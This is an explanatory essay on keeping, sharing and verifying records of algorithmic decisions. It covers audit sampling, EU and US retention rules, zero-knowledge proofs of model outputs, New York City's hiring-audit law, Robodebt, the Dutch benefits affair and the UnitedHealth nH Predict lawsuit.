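Nobody has to read all 20,000 records to learn something about them. Suppose an auditor picks 300 refusals at random, compares each explanation with the file, and finds none that the file fails to support. If the true share of unsupported explanations is p, the chance of this result is

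(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

At p = 1%, that chance is about 4.9%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of records gives roughly the same limit. Finding one unsupported explanation would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

With a limit of 1%, there could be nearly 200 unsupported explanations a year. The rate could also be much higher within a small group. If 15 of the 300 applicants were self-employed, the rate among them could be as high as 18%. If the auditor overlooks half of the unsupported explanations, the overall limit doubles to 2%.

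The auditor should draw the sample from a list of all refusals, such as the notices the lender mailed, because a sample drawn from the folder of explanations would miss any refusal that has none. Even a perfect result wouldn't show that the explanations are faithful, since the file may support a reason that wasn't the officer's real one.

### Reasons to keep less

A loan file may contain bank statements that reveal an illness or a divorce. EU data protection law requires organizations to keep personal data no longer than its purpose demands, and every saved prompt and summary adds another copy of these details. A database linking applicants' finances to the reasons they were refused would also be valuable to thieves. The lender can reduce both risks by deleting bank statements earlier than the score, version number and officer's note. But once the statements are gone, nobody can check whether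 the note was true, so the lender should keep them at least until the applicant's time to bring a claim has run out.

Handing over records usually takes more work than storing them. When a court ordered the insurer UnitedHealth to hand over documents about an algorithm, the company asked for 30 more days. Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* describes tens of thousands of documents spanning nearly a decade. A complaint about that volume is fair, but organizing records by decision from the start would make such searches easier.

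Legal exposure is a more serious objection, because it affects what people write. A careful note can become evidence against the lender, whereas "did not meet our criteria after full review" gives a plaintiff nothing to use. A company may even prefer not to find out whether it has a problem. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring tools, calls this deliberate ignorance. It explains that failing to publish the required bias audit could in theory cost an employer at most about $547,500 a year, but publishing one might expose it to a much larger discrimination case. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) advises employers to consider having outside lawyers run a "privileged review" of their bias audits. Legal privilege can limit exposure by keeping such a review out of an opponent's hands.

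Uninformative notes protect a lender only if the other side has to prove what happened. If the lender had to show that a score was only a minor factor, as deployers did under a presumption in Colorado's draft rules, an officer's detailed notes could be its best defense. Lawmakers could go further and let courts hold a missing record against whoever should have kept it. Protecting companies from liability for what they disclose would also encourage candor, but it would leave the people they harmed with less recourse.

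Officers may also write reasons to satisfy the auditor. If an audit only checks that every file contains a reason, officers will soon choose one from a menu. This is a good argument against shallow audits. Comparing the reasons with the files, as in the sample of 300, would expose many empty reasons.

### How long the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 set how long developers and deployers must keep those logs. The table compares these rules with two American laws.

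| Law | Who keeps records | What they keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 19 | Developer | Automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Deployer | Records needed to show compliance | Three years from the decision |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Developer | Records needed to show compliance, including version identifiers | Three years from the record's creation |
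| US credit law, Regulation B | Lender | The application and the information used to evaluate it | 25 months from the notice of refusal |

The EU AI Act's duties for credit scoring and other listed uses begin in December 2027, after a recent delay. Other laws can require logs to be kept longer than the Act's six-month minimum, and banks keep theirs under the rules for financial records. For everyone else, six months is short, since an applicant who learns of a loan denial in the seventh month may find that the log has been deleted. A log can also satisfy Article 12 of the Act without containing an explanation, because the article covers detecting risks and monitoring the system, not giving reasons for each decision.

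American credit law has a similar gap. Applicants have five years to sue, but the lender can discard the file after 25 months unless it learns of an investigation or a lawsuit first.

Colorado's two retention periods can also end at different times. Suppose the software firm writes its notes on version 4 in January 2027, and the lender uses that version to refuse someone in December 2029. The firm may delete the notes in January 2030, but the lender has to keep its own records until December 2032. The lender should therefore get a copy of the notes when it starts using the version. The Colorado General Assembly also left the contents of the records fairly open. The statute's examples include version identifiers and changelogs, but not the score, the prompt or the officer's notes. A refused applicant can ask for a human review, in which the reviewer considers the "available" primary evidence.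 If the lender has thrown away the file, the reviewer will have very little evidence to consider.

### Who may see which records

A lender can keep a record without showing it to everyone. The applicant needs to see their own file, score and summary, along with the officer's reason, because they are most likely to notice a missing loan. They have no claim to other applicants' files, so they can't see patterns across applicants.

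A regulator can audit decisions made with AI if it has access to all the records and can test the model. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Dun & Bradstreet case that a regulator can also examine trade secrets that the applicant may not see. An auditor hired by the deployer often has less access. *Null Compliance* points out that most employers rent their hiring tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect the vendor's system or training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that New York's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

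A court can compel either side to hand over material relevant to a claim, within reason, and can restrict sensitive documents to lawyers and experts. But it normally sees records only after someone has found enough evidence to sue.

The public mostly needs summary figures, such as error rates and approval rates for different groups, and a list of the systems in use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, sets a higher standard for governments in *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026). It wants any system that supports their consequential decisions to be explainable and auditable. New York City publishes an annual list of its agencies' algorithmic tools. However, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city relies on the agencies to report their own tools, so a reader can't tell what is missing.

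### Proving which model produced a score

Cryptography offers a way to check a secret model without seeing it. Let M be the scoring model, r a long random number, and H a hash function, which turns any file into a short string that in practice no other file will match. Before scoring anyone, the software firm publishes

c = H(M, r).

This is called a commitment. The firm can't swap in another model later, because the new model would not match c. Nobody can recover the model from c, and the random number stops people from guessing the weights and hashing each guess to check it.

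When the firm gives an applicant with data x a score of y, it also supplies a zero-knowledge proof. Anyone can check this proof to confirm that the firm has a model M that matches c and that M(x) = y, but the proof reveals nothing more about the model. For example, the applicant could confirm that the committed model gives a score of 560 for an income of 50 and a debt of 30, without learning the weights.

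In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed using these tools to show that an organization making automated decisions applied the same announced procedure to everyone. One of their examples is the American lottery for immigrant visas. Officials could commit to the source of their random numbers in advance, which would prevent anyone from rerunning the draw to make a friend win.

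Proofs for large models used to be impractically slow. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported a method that could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. That year Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues showed how a developer could prove the results of some audits without revealing the model or its training data. Fifteen minutes per summary would still be too slow for routine lending but might be acceptable for a sample of summaries or a disputed case.

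The proof establishes only that the committed model produced 560. It doesn't show that the applicant's income and debt were correct, that the weights were fair, or what the officer did with the score. Similarly, a firm could prove that a certain language model wrote the summary from 14 particular pages, but the summary would still leave out the loan. Scores can also reveal a simple model, however good the proofs are. The lender's formula has three unknown numbers, so three applicants who compared their data and scores could usually work out those numbers.

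Commitments are useful without the proofs and take much less computation. The lender could hash each day's records and deposit the hash with an outside body. If someone altered a summary after a complaint, the hash would no longer match. But this only protects what the lender recorded, including any mistakes, and can't reveal events the lender never logged.

### New York City's hiring-tool law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use some hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The same tool can therefore be covered at one employer and not at another, and each employer judges for itself whether the law applies.

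For *Null Compliance*, 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not say how many of the other employers broke the law, because an employer with no report might not use a covered tool, might have decided its tool was exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. Outsiders can learn almost nothing from a missing record if the employer alone decides whether one is required.

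*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 116 published audits from 44 reports. The key figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American agencies often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below that level.

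Missing data made many of the ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose another 50 people applied in the example and nobody recorded their sex. If all 50 were women, the ratio for women would be 0.53 if the tool rejected them all and 1.2 if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the real audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones. Privacy and accountability conflict here because an auditor can't measure differences between groups without knowing who belongs to them.

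Some audits used "test data" made up of scores from a random number generator, which can't be used to measure how a tool treats real candidates. Employers and auditors also often replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, and one report vanished before Gerchick and colleagues had saved it properly. Without version numbers, they couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between two audits. They recommend a central public archive and a rule against overwriting old reports.

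Official oversight was also weak. A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller, summarized by DLA Piper, found that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right agency. The city has since accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. Much of the evidence was already public, but records do little for accountability if the agency checking them doesn't know what to look for.

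### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair

Under Robodebt, Australia's income-averaging system, the government asked people to disprove debts with payslips from as early as 2010, which many no longer had. Few people could have expected to need records that old.

In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled several times that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people could not use them. The government did not appeal, but it continued the scheme until it conceded a court case in November 2019. By then the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

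A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned about the averaging plan in 2014, before it began, and that officials later misled the Ombudsman who investigated it. The commission could establish who knew what because emails, drafts and legal advice had survived. This evidence also supported a new claim for compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

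The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and often demanded that they repay everything. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check. Nationality was one of the model's inputs, and the country's data protection authority later ruled that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials who reviewed high-risk applications received no information about why the model had selected each one. Without that information, they could hardly notice a discriminatory pattern or tell a parent what had raised suspicion.

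Some parents who asked for their files received pages that were almost entirely blacked out. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in March 2017 that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but parliament did not see her memo until 2020. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. In both countries, crucial records existed for years but the people who needed them could not see them, so keeping records longer would not have helped on its own.

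### The UnitedHealth litigation

The outcome of an American lawsuit now depends on how much an algorithm influenced decisions about medical care. Gene Lokken, aged 91, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023. They allege that the company used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage. The program estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing the patient with about six million others.

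The judge dismissed several claims but let the contract claims proceed, because the insurer had promised in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes these decisions.

Potter (2026), writing as a critic of the industry, reviews the evidence in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. According to the complaint, patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% figure covers only denials that were appealed, though people often quote it as the program's error rate. Of 100,000 patients denied care, about 200 would appeal and 180 would win. Their results provide almost no information about the other 99,800, who may have had weaker cases or been too ill to fight. A random sample of 300 denials would be more informative than all 200 appeals.

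Potter also reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the program's projections, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If accurate, this is stronger evidence of influence than a high rate of agreement, because the target gave staff a reason to follow the program even when they disagreed with it. A log of individual decisions would not include the target.

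The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on March 9, required UnitedHealth to produce much of the evidence the plaintiffs wanted, including documents about how nH Predict works, what it was for, and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment. The order also covered oversight by the company's AI review board, and the evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who recommended how much care patients should get. Many of the documents go back to 2017, two years before the company says it began using the program, so the plaintiffs can compare practices before and after. The court noted a Senate report that the denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the change. The timing suggests the program contributed, but other changes at the same time could account for part of the increase.

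The court did not require UnitedHealth to hand over the program's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines because it considered them irrelevant to a contract claim. This limit seems reasonable when the question is who made the decisions, since the targets and training materials are better evidence of that than the code. It would be a poor limit if the dispute were about whether the predictions were accurate or fair.

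In the latest ruling, the *Scheduling Order* (2026) of September 1, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint and moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to October 14. The amendment concerned a defense based on rates filed with regulators. The plaintiffs had opposed it in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), arguing that it came more than a year late. Neither ruling decides whether nH Predict shaped the denials.

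UnitedHealth has published reviews of its own practices. One, released in November 2026, examined how its insurance arm writes the medical criteria for coverage and found few faults. Parduhn (2026) points out in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that the review did not examine how the company applies those criteria to the more than 48 million people in its plans. Examining that would require checking a random sample of denials against the patients' medical records.
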